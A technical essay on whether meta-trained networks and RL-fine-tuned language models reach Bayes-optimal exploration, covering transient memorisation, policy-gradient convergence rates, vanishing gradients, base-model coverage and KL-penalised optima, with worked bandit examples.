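In this experiment σ² was 0.25, so a list whose total squared error was 1 higher than another's had about 14 per cent as much influence. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the weights directly to the examples while pulling them towards zero. It requires no information about which lists occurred in training.

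With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with tens of thousands they matched them closely, even on new tasks.

For any limited set of tasks, the memorising predictor is the optimum of the training objective. Raventós and colleagues found that more training brought networks closer to it only when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which for their main network lay between 16,384 and 32,768. With more tasks than that, additional training made the network more like ridge regression, although the memorising predictor would have had a lower training loss. Networks trained above the threshold were close to Bayes-optimal for the wider family of tasks but not for the distribution that generated their training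 data.

To test whether the networks just needed more time, the researchers trained a smaller transformer for two million steps instead of 500,000. Its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. They acknowledge that this run was also limited and that its learning rate decreased over time, so it cannot rule out a very late change.

Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold, as one would expect if a larger network can memorise more tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold. But limited precision alone does not explain the results. When the researchers blurred the memorising predictor's prior to cover a region around each training task, the transformer still did better on new tasks than the best blurred version.

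### Solutions that appear and vanish

Just below the threshold, a network can learn the generalising solution and then lose it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) follows this process in a small transformer trained on a similar regression problem.

| Training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Goes straight to the memorising predictor |
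| 16 to 128 | Moves towards ridge regression, then turns to the memorising predictor |
| 182 or 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Goes to ridge regression and stays there |

For networks in the second row, performance on new tasks improves and then gets worse, while the training loss keeps falling. Stopping such a run early would produce a different kind of predictor than letting it finish.

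Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Their explanation borrows a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution after n training samples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + complexity × log n.

The first term grows faster than the second, so the formula can favour a simple solution early and a more accurate one later. If the memorising solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its complexity is higher by 20, the formula favours the generalising solution up to about 20,000 samples. Adding tasks makes the two predictors more similar, which shrinks the difference in loss. If the difference falls to 0.005, the switch to memorising comes at about 43,000 samples, and later still if the added tasks also make the memorising solution more complex.

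The researchers' measurements partly support this. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it exceeded that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the generalising solution became temporary. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate unexpectedly levelled off. The formula also describes Bayesian inference over weights rather than the gradient-based training used for these networks. It implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those trained on 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity and too little training among the possible reasons but do not settle on one.

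Wurgaft and colleagues found the same shift between generalising and memorising in three settings: regression, classification, and predicting the colour of balls drawn from urns. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of a generalising predictor and a memorising one, with weights that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity and on the amount of training. With three adjustable parameters, the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without access to their internal weights. It also predicted that the time networks take to change from generalising to memorising would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the experiments showed this trend.

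Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a possible reason why the change sometimes never happens. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A memorising network identifies which training chain produced the sequence and uses the probabilities it learned for that chain. A generalising network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them.

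The researchers identified the separate circuits inside the transformer that carry out these two methods, and found evidence for two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the memorising circuit develops before the generalising one can take over. Between the two, the generalising circuit develops first and later gives way. The time it lasts grows roughly as

1 / (upper threshold − number of chains)²,

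so halving the distance to the upper threshold makes it last about four times as long. Above that threshold, Gibson and colleagues hypothesise, it lasts indefinitely, because the network cannot reliably store and retrieve the individual chains.

If they are right, a network above the upper threshold cannot represent the training optimum, so longer training would not help. Just below the threshold, the network could reach the optimum but might need an impractically long time. An experimenter who watched the loss level off would struggle to tell these cases apart. The upper threshold is also partly an extrapolation, since no experiment can show that a solution lasts forever.

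These experiments on limited task sets show that a network can adapt in a nearly Bayesian way with a prior that differs from its training distribution. They all involved prediction, so they do not show where the thresholds would be for an agent trained on reward, or whether such an agent would have them.

### Random and pretrained starting points

A Bayes-optimal agent should be a fixed point of training whatever the initial weights were, because no change to its weights could raise its expected return. But the initial weights can affect whether training reaches such an agent.

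Mikulik and colleagues ran training ten times on each task, always starting from small random weights. Such weights give a network no strong preference for either arm, so it tries both from the beginning and receives rewards from each. The training objective also included a term for the randomness of the agent's choices, which researchers commonly use to keep a policy from settling on one action too soon. A pretrained network may instead begin with strong preferences. If these keep it from exploring, it can get stuck on a poorer policy, like the agent in the earlier example that always pulls the known arm.

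In their 2025 experiment, described earlier, Genewein and colleagues did start from pretrained networks. They pretrained them on coins of every bias, then trained them on a mixture of two coins. When all the weights could change, both LSTMs and transformers reached the Bayes-optimal predictor for the new mixture, despite having been pretrained on a different prior.

The conditions were favourable, though. Both coins belonged to the family that the networks had already learned, and the second stage was long compared with the first. Both stages had 1,000 updates, but the second used sequences half as long and a learning rate five times as high. The networks also learned from prediction error, so they did not have to explore.

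The regression experiments give a further reason for caution, because they suggest that a network that starts from a good general solution may stay near it well after a better one for its new training tasks exists. Raventós and colleagues compared the weights of networks trained on limited and unlimited sets of tasks. When the limited set was large, the two networks lay in the same low-loss region, but with fewer than 8,192 tasks, the loss rose steeply along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Training does not have to follow a straight line, and the networks that Carroll and colleagues studied did move from near ridge regression to the memorising predictor, but the move took longer the more tasks there were.

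## What convergence means and how slow it can be

A network can stop improving before it reaches the optimum, as the experiments with limited task sets showed. Strictly, training has converged when further training would not change the policy, and even then the policy may not be optimal. In practice, researchers use "convergence" for several weaker findings, most of which can be true of an agent that never explores.

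### Five meanings of convergence

In the two-pull game from the background section, an agent that always takes the known arm earns 1.100 on average and the Bayes-optimal agent earns 1.108. Suppose an agent explores with probability p, meaning that it tries the unknown arm first and then makes the best use of the result. Otherwise it takes the known arm twice. People might say that this agent's training has converged for any of these reasons:

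- The reward curve is flat, so the average return has not visibly risen for some time. If p is 0.01, doubling it would raise the average return by only 0.00008, which no ordinary plot would show.
- The gradient is close to zero, so the next update will barely change the weights. In this game the gradient is equally small at p = 0.01 and at p = 0.99.
- The policy is at a local optimum, so no small change in the weights would raise the expected return. The agent with p = 0.01 is not at one, because exploring slightly more often would always help.
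- The return is close to the best possible. An agent that never explores meets this standard, with 99.2 per cent of the optimal return.
- The agent behaves almost exactly as the optimal policy would after the same histories. An agent that never explores fails this test on the first pull of every game.

Only the last of these supports the claim that an agent has become Bayes-optimal.

### The speed of learning to explore

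Let a single adjustable number θ, called a logit, determine the probability of exploring through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is 1.1 + pD, where D is the advantage of exploring, 1/120 or about 0.0083. The gradient with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)D.

The same expression follows from the general formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020). In that formula, the gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. An action the agent rarely takes therefore has a small gradient, even if its reward is high.

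Suppose training follows this gradient in small steps with a learning rate of 1. The logit then grows by p(1 − p)D per update. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the logit, it grows by about p²(1 − p)²D. Integrating gives the number of updates needed to reach p = 0.5:

[ 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) ] / D.

The number of updates needed is 13.3/D starting from p = 0.1 and 108/D starting from p = 0.01. With D = 1/120, that is about 1,600 and 13,000 updates. For most of them, p and the expected return barely change. Starting from p = 0.01, the first 1,000 updates raise p only to 0.011 and the expected return by less than 0.00001.

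Progress slows again after the halfway point, because the factor 1 − p shrinks. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 108/D updates. A larger advantage speeds up the whole process, so in the three-pull game, where D is 0.075, p rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 1,400 updates.

### Sampling noise

The calculation so far assumes exact gradients, but an RL algorithm has to estimate them from the games the agent plays, and luck affects the return of each game far more than the strategy does. Two pulls of the known arm have a variance of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. An exploring agent earns 2 with probability 0.333, 1 with probability 0.442 and 0 with probability 0.225, which gives a variance of 0.547. After n games with each strategy, the standard error of the difference between their average returns is

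square root of [ (0.495 + 0.547) / n ].

This equals D when n is about 15,000 and falls to half of D at the 60,000 games mentioned earlier. The evidence is still weak at 15,000 games, because the worse strategy would come out ahead about 16 per cent of the time.

An agent that rarely explores does not divide its games equally. If it explores with probability p, the total number of games before D equals one standard error is

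[ 0.547/p + 0.495/(1 − p) ] / D².

Spreading these games over many small updates does not reduce the number. While p stays near its starting value, the expected change in the logit grows in proportion to the number of games, and the random change grows in proportion to the square root of that number. The two become equal after the number of games given by the formula, whatever the learning rate.

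| Starting p | Updates to reach p = 0.5, exact gradients | Games before D equals one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 87,000 |
| 0.01 | 13,000 | 790,000 |
| 0.001 | 122,000 | 7.9 million |

These figures assume a policy with one logit, a constant learning rate, and an algorithm that subtracts the average return from each result to reduce noise. Without that subtraction, an agent that rarely explores would need about three times as many games. Real networks share weights between situations, so they might learn to explore from other tasks where exploring helps more.

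### Exploring before the agent can use the result

The calculation also assumes that an exploring agent already responds correctly to what it finds. Suppose instead that after a success it stays with the unknown arm only with probability q, and otherwise returns to the known arm. The advantage of exploring becomes

−0.050 + 0.058q,

which is positive only if q is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. An agent that stays half the time earns 1.079 when it explores, less than if it had taken the known arm twice.

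If q has its own logit, training can improve both parts of the behaviour, but at first it makes the agent explore less. When training starts from p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 and uses exact gradients, p falls because exploring does not yet increase expected reward, and q rises slowly because the agent practises its response only when it explores. By the time q reaches 6/7, after about 3,800 updates at a learning rate of 1, p has fallen to 0.032. It then rises, reaching 0.5 after about 12,600 updates in total, compared with 1,600 for an agent that could use the result from the start.

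As p declines, the expected return rises from 1.098 to 1.100. A researcher who looked only at the reward curve would see a small improvement and then a plateau, while the agent was becoming less likely to discover the better strategy.

### Global convergence and its cost

The agent in this example eventually recovers, and theorems guarantee recovery for a broad class of problems when the policy is a tabular softmax. Such a policy has a separate logit for every action in every state. The softmax function turns the logits in a state into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

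*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2021) with the first proof that such a policy converges to the optimum if the learning rate is small enough. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes. Mei and colleagues supplied a rate. For a choice among several actions with a suitable learning rate, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most

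1 / (c² t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. They also proved that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the slow finish in the one-logit example is typical of the method.

The bound is weak if c is small, and c can be much smaller than the starting probability. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is already close to the optimum after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, training first moves the policy towards the second-best action, and the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from that action.

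Adding a reward for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, makes convergence much faster in theory, but it changes which policy is optimal. In the two-pull game, if this reward is 0.01 times the entropy of the choice between the two strategies, the best policy explores about 70 per cent of the time instead of always.

In problems with many steps, the guarantee also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Mei and colleagues show why with a set of separate bandit problems, one of which never appears in training. The gradient for that problem is always zero, so training can converge to a policy that does badly on it. Meta-training doesn't satisfy this condition, because the state includes the history, and every trial starts with an empty history.

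Even when the condition holds, convergence can take impractically long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state, in which training has exact gradients, starts from every state equally often and begins with all actions equally likely. With S states, a learning rate of η and a discount factor of γ, the number of updates needed to get within a moderate distance of the optimum is at least of order

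(1/η) × S^(2^(c/(1 − γ))),

where c is a constant. Such growth is even faster than exponential in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter.

The difficulty comes from a chain of states in which learning the right action in one state depends on having learned it in earlier ones. Until then, training pushes the policy towards the wrong action in the later state, and this takes a long time to undo. Each main state takes at least roughly the time needed for the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and the one two places after that at least about 5.6 million.

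This is a worst case for one algorithm. Li and colleagues contrast it with the natural policy gradient, which corrects for the way small probabilities shrink the gradient. The number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of states. In the one-logit example, this correction removes the factor p(1 − p), so the logit grows by D per update and the agent gets from p = 0.01 to 0.5 in about 550 updates instead of 13,000. The correction does not make D any easier to estimate from sampled games.

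Most of these theorems measure convergence by return. If the allowed shortfall is 0.01, the agent that never explores already meets it in the two-pull game.

### Rewards that barely vary

Language models choose tokens through a softmax, so they have a similar problem with small gradients. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most

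6 × L × G × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3).

Here L is the length of the output and G measures how strongly the network's logits respond to changes in its weights. The standard deviation measures how much the reward varies across the outputs the model might give to that prompt. If nearly all of them have the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor. A similar result holds for PPO, an algorithm that developers often use for language models. PPO limits how far each round of updates can move the policy.

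The theorem treats the reward as fixed once the model has written its output, so random rewards like those in the bandit game do not count as useful variation. Returns in that game vary a lot, but mostly because of luck, and the two strategies have almost the same average return.

Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had a considerable number of prompts with low rewards that barely varied, and RL raised the reward on these prompts less than on others. This could have happened because the models rarely sampled a good answer, so the researchers also ran experiments with few enough possible answers to compute exact gradients. They pretrained small classifiers to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded a different label. RL still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable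 time, while supervised training on the rewarded label succeeded quickly.

In a simplified linear model, RL provably needs time of at least order 1/s², where s is the initial standard deviation of the reward, while supervised training needs only about ln(1/s). Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies 1/s² by 100 but only doubles ln(1/s).

On a question-answering dataset, raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly and adding entropy regularisation all failed to help. A preliminary stage of supervised training raised the average training reward after RL from 0.10 to 0.54. When that stage used only 1 per cent of the prompts and 40 per cent of the usual number of updates, RL still reached 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after the full stage. The researchers did not test large models or rewards learned from human feedback.

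The choice of scorer also affects the speed of training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a more accurate scorer can train a model more slowly than a less accurate one if it gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs the model currently produces. A scorer that works well for one starting model may therefore work poorly for another.

### Which conditions language-model training meets

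RL fine-tuning meets few of the conditions for guaranteed convergence, but it often meets those for vanishing gradients.

| Condition | Result that uses it | Position in RL fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy and bounded rewards | All of the theorems above | Usually met |
| A separate logit for each action in each state | Mei and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Not met, because situations share weights |
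| Exact gradients | Mei and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Not met, because the algorithm samples outputs |
| Training can start from any state | Mei and colleagues | Not met, because training starts from a limited set of prompts |
| Nearly equal rewards for all likely outputs | Razin and colleagues | Met for prompts the model almost always gets right or wrong |

Training may still succeed when a theorem's conditions fail. With shared weights, learning one task can improve a model's behavior on another, which cannot happen with a table of separate logits. The worst case of Li and colleagues also does not establish that language models need exponential time. These theorems leave open whether a particular fine-tuning run will reach the optimum.

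### How the base model affects the cost of RL

Recent theory concentrates on a property of the base model, the pretrained model from which RL starts. Researchers call it coverage, and it describes how readily the model produces good responses before RL. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by averaging the following quantity over prompts:

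1 / (probability that the model gives an optimal response).

This is the average number of attempts needed to get the first optimal response, so a lower number means better coverage. If exploring were the optimal response in the one-logit example, a starting p of 0.01 would give an average of 100 attempts.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for RL and similar methods to succeed. It also finds that learning to predict the next token tends to improve coverage, even though the prediction loss can be a poor guide to later performance. In a controlled experiment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used supervised training to vary how often Qwen models produced a chosen string, then used RL to reward them for producing it. Models that almost never produced the string before RL failed to learn it.

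Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many times the algorithm must query the scorer to train a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, this number grows roughly in proportion to 1/α + 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. If the base model is no more likely than random guessing to give the correct response, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth if the scorer scores only complete responses.

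A scorer that checks each token as the model writes it can remove the exponential growth in attempts. If the correct response has ten tokens, with ten options for each, blind guessing takes about 10 billion attempts on average, while finding the tokens one at a time takes on the order of 100. But this requires a scorer that can identify a correct partial response, and immediate reward doesn't always do that. In the two-arm game, the first pull of the unknown arm has a lower expected reward than a pull of the known arm, so a scorer that judged each pull by its immediate reward would discourage exploring.

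Better algorithms can reduce the number of scored examples without removing the need for coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the base model with the best policy under a KL penalty. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the best policy and the base model give to the same response. Algorithms that deliberately seek informative responses can learn from a modest number of scored examples even if this ratio is large. However, the number of responses the algorithm has to generate is at least of the order of the smaller of two quantities:

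- the coverage ratio
- e^(R/β), where R is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

A weak penalty makes the second quantity enormous, so coverage then usually sets the limit.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out that PPO and GRPO, another common algorithm for training language models, make no progress if the initial model almost never earns a reward. They added a bonus for responses that differ from one another in the model's internal representation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their model solved as many within 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did within 256. The bonus rewards diversity among complete answers, so it does not directly teach a model to gather information about an unknown task.

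### Losing coverage during training

A model with good initial coverage can still converge slowly if training destroys that coverage. Huang and colleagues proved that this can happen with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. In their example, the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. As training raises the expected reward, the probability of that response falls until it is exponentially small. Expected reward then plateaus, and the number of updates needed to come within ε of the optimum grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Dividing ε by four roughly doubles the exponent.

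The decline in exploring calculated earlier is a mild version of the same process. In both cases, the policy improves by moving towards mediocre choices, which makes the best choice rarer and its gradient smaller.

Huang and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the reference policy, does not prevent this in their example. The penalty must be weak for the model to get near the optimum, and a weak penalty has a substantial effect only after the probability of the optimal response has collapsed.

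Their remedy is to reset the reference policy repeatedly to the latest version of the model and apply a strong penalty in each round. Each round makes only a small improvement, but the improvements add up. If every round were solved exactly, the shortfall after t rounds would be at most

ln(C) / (ηt),

where C is the base model's coverage value and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The probability of an optimal response would never fall. Huang and colleagues also analysed simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, and proved that the total number of updates grows only polynomially with C and 1/ε.

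These proofs use policies with fixed features, where each prompt leads to one complete response and one reward. A trial in which an agent gathers information over many steps is harder, because the optimal response is a strategy that depends on what the agent observes. If the strategy needs five unusual choices in a row and the base model makes each with probability 0.1, the model completes the sequence about once in 100,000 trials. Coverage of the strategy can therefore be poor even when the model is capable of every step.

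## What starting from a pretrained model changes

The pretrained model that RL starts from affects the speed of training, as the previous section showed. It can also affect which policy is optimal, because many developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

### The task prior and the reference policy

Researchers use "prior" to mean either a Bayesian agent's task prior or the reference policy, which is the model before RL. The task prior gives a probability to every task the agent might face. In the two-arm game, it treats every payment probability of the unknown arm as equally likely, so one success raises the expected payment to 2/3. The reference policy gives a probability to every output the model might produce. For example, it might pull the unknown arm first in 10 per cent of two-arm games.

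A model's belief about the task and its reference policy do not determine each other. Two models could both put the expected payment at 2/3 after one success, but one could explore in 10 per cent of games and the other in 90 per cent. The belief changes within a game as results come in, while the weights stay fixed. RL changes the weights over many games, which moves the model away from its reference policy.

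### Pretraining as meta-training on text

A document in the pretraining data resembles a task in meta-training. The network's input doesn't state who wrote the text or why, so the network has to infer both from the words so far. The training signal is the log-loss, so the earlier argument about coins applies. The predictor with the lowest loss weights every possible kind of author by its probability given the text, then averages those authors' probabilities for the next word.

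Pretraining is therefore a form of meta-training, but its ideal endpoint is a good predictor of authors and not an agent that maximises return. Suppose the training text contains many records of the two-pull game, written by three kinds of player:

- Cautious players, who wrote 90 per cent of the records, take the known arm twice.
- Explorers, who wrote 5 per cent, try the unknown arm and make the best use of the result.
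- Gamblers, who wrote the other 5 per cent, pull the unknown arm twice whatever happens.

If the ideal predictor plays by continuing such a record, it pulls the unknown arm first in 10 per cent of games. When that pull fails, the player is equally likely to be an explorer or a gambler. The predictor is perfectly Bayesian about what players will do, so it pulls the unknown arm again half the time, even though the known arm is clearly better by then. Its average reward is 1.095, less than the 1.100 an agent gets if it never explores.

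A prompt can change this behaviour without adding evidence about the arms. If the record begins by describing the player as an expert, the predictor assigns a higher probability to the player being an explorer, so it explores more often.

### Tests of Bayesian prediction

Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and several research groups, including Xie and colleagues in 2021, have described it as approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property. When the order of the observations doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its later forecasts. After one success, for example, the forecast for the unknown arm is 2/3. The next pull will change it to 3/4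 with probability 2/3 or to 1/2 with probability 1/3, which average to 2/3.

The researchers gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, a series of random outcomes and had them continue it. If a model is Bayesian, the average of the outcomes it generates should not drift as the series goes on. The test does not require knowing the model's prior, because after enough observations all reasonable priors lead to nearly the same result.

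Most models passed when the prompt contained 50 outcomes of a biased coin and they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions of it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

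Failures on long series are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1 per cent chance of deviating from Bayesian prediction at each step will deviate at least once in 22 per cent of 25-step series and 63 per cent of 100-step series. Falck and colleagues recognised this problem and based their checks mainly on short series.

On the coin test, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest this may be because the two newer models had gone through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. If so, training after pretraining can make a model's predictions less Bayesian.

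In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that such violations don't simply refute the Bayesian account, because a model can be close to Bayesian on average and still depart from it on any particular prompt. Transformers often give different predictions when the same examples appear in a different order, which an exact Bayesian would not do if the order carries no information. Chlon and colleagues measure how much this increases log-loss and trace it to the positional encoding, the part of the network that represents where each token stands. Averaging the predictions over many orders removes some of the added loss.

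Two later tests are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because larger models may be getting closer to Bayes' rule without yet following it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pretrained models update their probabilities more consistently with the rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models still generally violate the rule when they update in context, but suggests that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates.

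### Tests of exploration

A model can predict well without exploring well, so researchers have also tested language models on bandit problems. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model received a written description of a bandit and the history of earlier pulls, then chose the next arm. In the main version, one of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. Most games lasted 100 pulls.

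The researchers could run only 10 or 20 games for most combinations of model and prompt. With so few games, total reward was too noisy to separate good agents from bad ones, so they looked for signs of long-term failure instead. One sign was that the model never chose the best arm after a certain point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in more than 60 per cent of 500-pull games. Another was that the model kept choosing all the arms about equally often.

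A Bayes-optimal agent can also settle on the wrong arm, because it stops exploring when further information is not worth the reward it would give up. A single game that ends this way is therefore only weak evidence that the player is not Bayes-optimal. But GPT-4 failed far more often than Thompson sampling and about as often as a greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the best average so far.

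The only combination that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw history with the number of pulls and average reward of each arm. Its reward was comparable to Thompson sampling's. GPT-4 failed when the same prompt gave the raw history instead. For this bandit, the counts and averages contain all the evidence a Bayesian would need, so the researchers had already done part of the agent's task by summarizing the history.

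Tests from 2025 and 2026 found similar problems in other models:

- *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to the worse of two arms if the prompt does not tell them to explore.
- In *TextBandit* (2025), four small models had to choose without reasoning first. Qwen3-4B picked the best arm 89 per cent of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B managed only 38 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-2 did worse still.
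- *Failing to Explore* (2026) compares models with simple explore-then-exploit rules on several interactive tasks. The simple rules won on every task and at every budget. When searching for the highest point of a hidden function, models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts near it.
- *Semantic Bandits* (2026) finds that associations from pretraining bias how models explore. In its preliminary runs, two models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, while Qwen3-14B did about as well as Qwen3-32B.

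Much of this evidence comes from small open models or from GPT-4, and the strongest models of 2026 may explore better. Most of the models had gone through further training after pretraining, so the tests do not isolate the effect of pretraining. Even so, these results make it unsafe to assume that a language model already explores well when RL begins.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Suppose developers now apply RL with a KL penalty. Let π0(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to output y, r(y) the reward for that output, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

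[ sum over y of π(y) × r(y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π0).

The best policy turns out to be

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward:

r(y) = β × [ ln π*(y) − ln π0(y) + ln Z ].

Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms that contain π0 and leaves

β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

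Fully converged training therefore reweights the reference policy by exp(reward/β). If one output earns β more reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. An output to which the reference policy assigns zero probability stays at zero, just as a Bayesian never comes to believe in a task with zero prior probability.

As β shrinks to zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and regard it as a flaw of ordinary RL, because a language model should be able to produce varied text. But when one action has the highest expected return after a given history, a Bayes-optimal agent in an unknown task always takes it, so any variety the penalty preserves there lowers expected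 return.

### Bayesian inference over outputs

Like Bayes' rule, the formula for π* multiplies a prior by a weight and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference. The hypotheses are complete sequences of tokens, and the prior is the reference policy. The evidence is the assumption that the output is "optimal", which has probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β) given output y.

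In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the weight is then that probability. Suppose the reference policy gives three replies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they are inoffensive with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are about 22, 33 and 44 per cent. These are the probabilities of each reply given that it is inoffensive.

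Exact inference over all possible texts is impossible, so RL approximates it by adjusting the weights to bring the model closer to π*. Statisticians call this variational inference. The network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case even ideal training can only approximate it.

This kind of inference differs from a Bayesian agent's inference in almost every respect.

| | Bayesian agent | Training with a KL penalty |
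|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Tasks the agent might be facing | Outputs the model might produce |
| Prior | Task prior | Reference policy |
| Evidence | Observations and rewards in the current task | Assumed optimality, scored by the reward |
| When it happens | Within a task, with fixed weights | During training, as the weights change |
| Result | A belief about the task | A new policy |

Korbak's result therefore does not show that the trained model infers which task it faces. A model could match π* perfectly in a setting with only one task, where there is nothing to infer.

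The two kinds of inference also give different answers in the two-arm game, where the machine supplies part of the record. Suppose a reference policy explores in 10 per cent of games, and we keep only the games in which both pulls paid out. Both pulls pay out in 33.3 per cent of games for a player who explores and 30.3 per cent for one who sticks to the known arm. The player therefore explored in 10.9 per cent of the games we keep. A perfect score is only weak evidence of exploring because it mostly reflects luck. The policy that maximises return nevertheless explores in every game.

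RL can change the model's pulls but not the machine's payments, so the weight for each pull has to use the expected return over those payments instead of the return of a particular game.

### The two-arm game with a penalty

Assume that the model already makes the best second pull, so that training only changes how often it explores. If p0 is the probability of exploring under the reference policy and D is the advantage of exploring, the optimal probability p satisfies

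p/(1 − p) = [ p0/(1 − p0) ] × exp(D/β).

In the two-pull game, D is 1/120, or about 0.0083. With p0 = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is 1.087, so p rises only from 10 to 10.8 per cent. The table gives the optimum for other cases.

| Penalty β | Two pulls, starting at 10% | Two pulls, starting at 1% | Three pulls, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 19.0% |
| 0.01 | 20.4% | 2.3% | 99.5% |
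| 0.001 | 99.8% | 97.7% | Over 99.9% |

These results assume that training has fully converged, with no sampling error. At β = 0.1 the result is still far from the Bayes-optimal policy, which explores every time. Going from exploring 10 per cent of the time to always exploring would add a penalty of β × ln(10), or 0.23, and raise the return by less than 0.01.

The effect depends on how large β is relative to the difference in reward. If a useful question turns a failed answer into a correct one, with rewards of 0 and 1, the odds of asking it still rise by a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The penalty mainly suppresses behaviour with a small average benefit, which often includes exploration.

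Developers have set β in different ways. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training, the first work to apply RL from human feedback to language models chose a target distance from the reference policy and adjusted β to keep the model near that distance. Later projects mostly returned to a small fixed value. A current open-source training library uses 0.05. If its reward scale were the same as the two-pull game's, that value would raise exploration in the game from 10 to 11.6 per cent.

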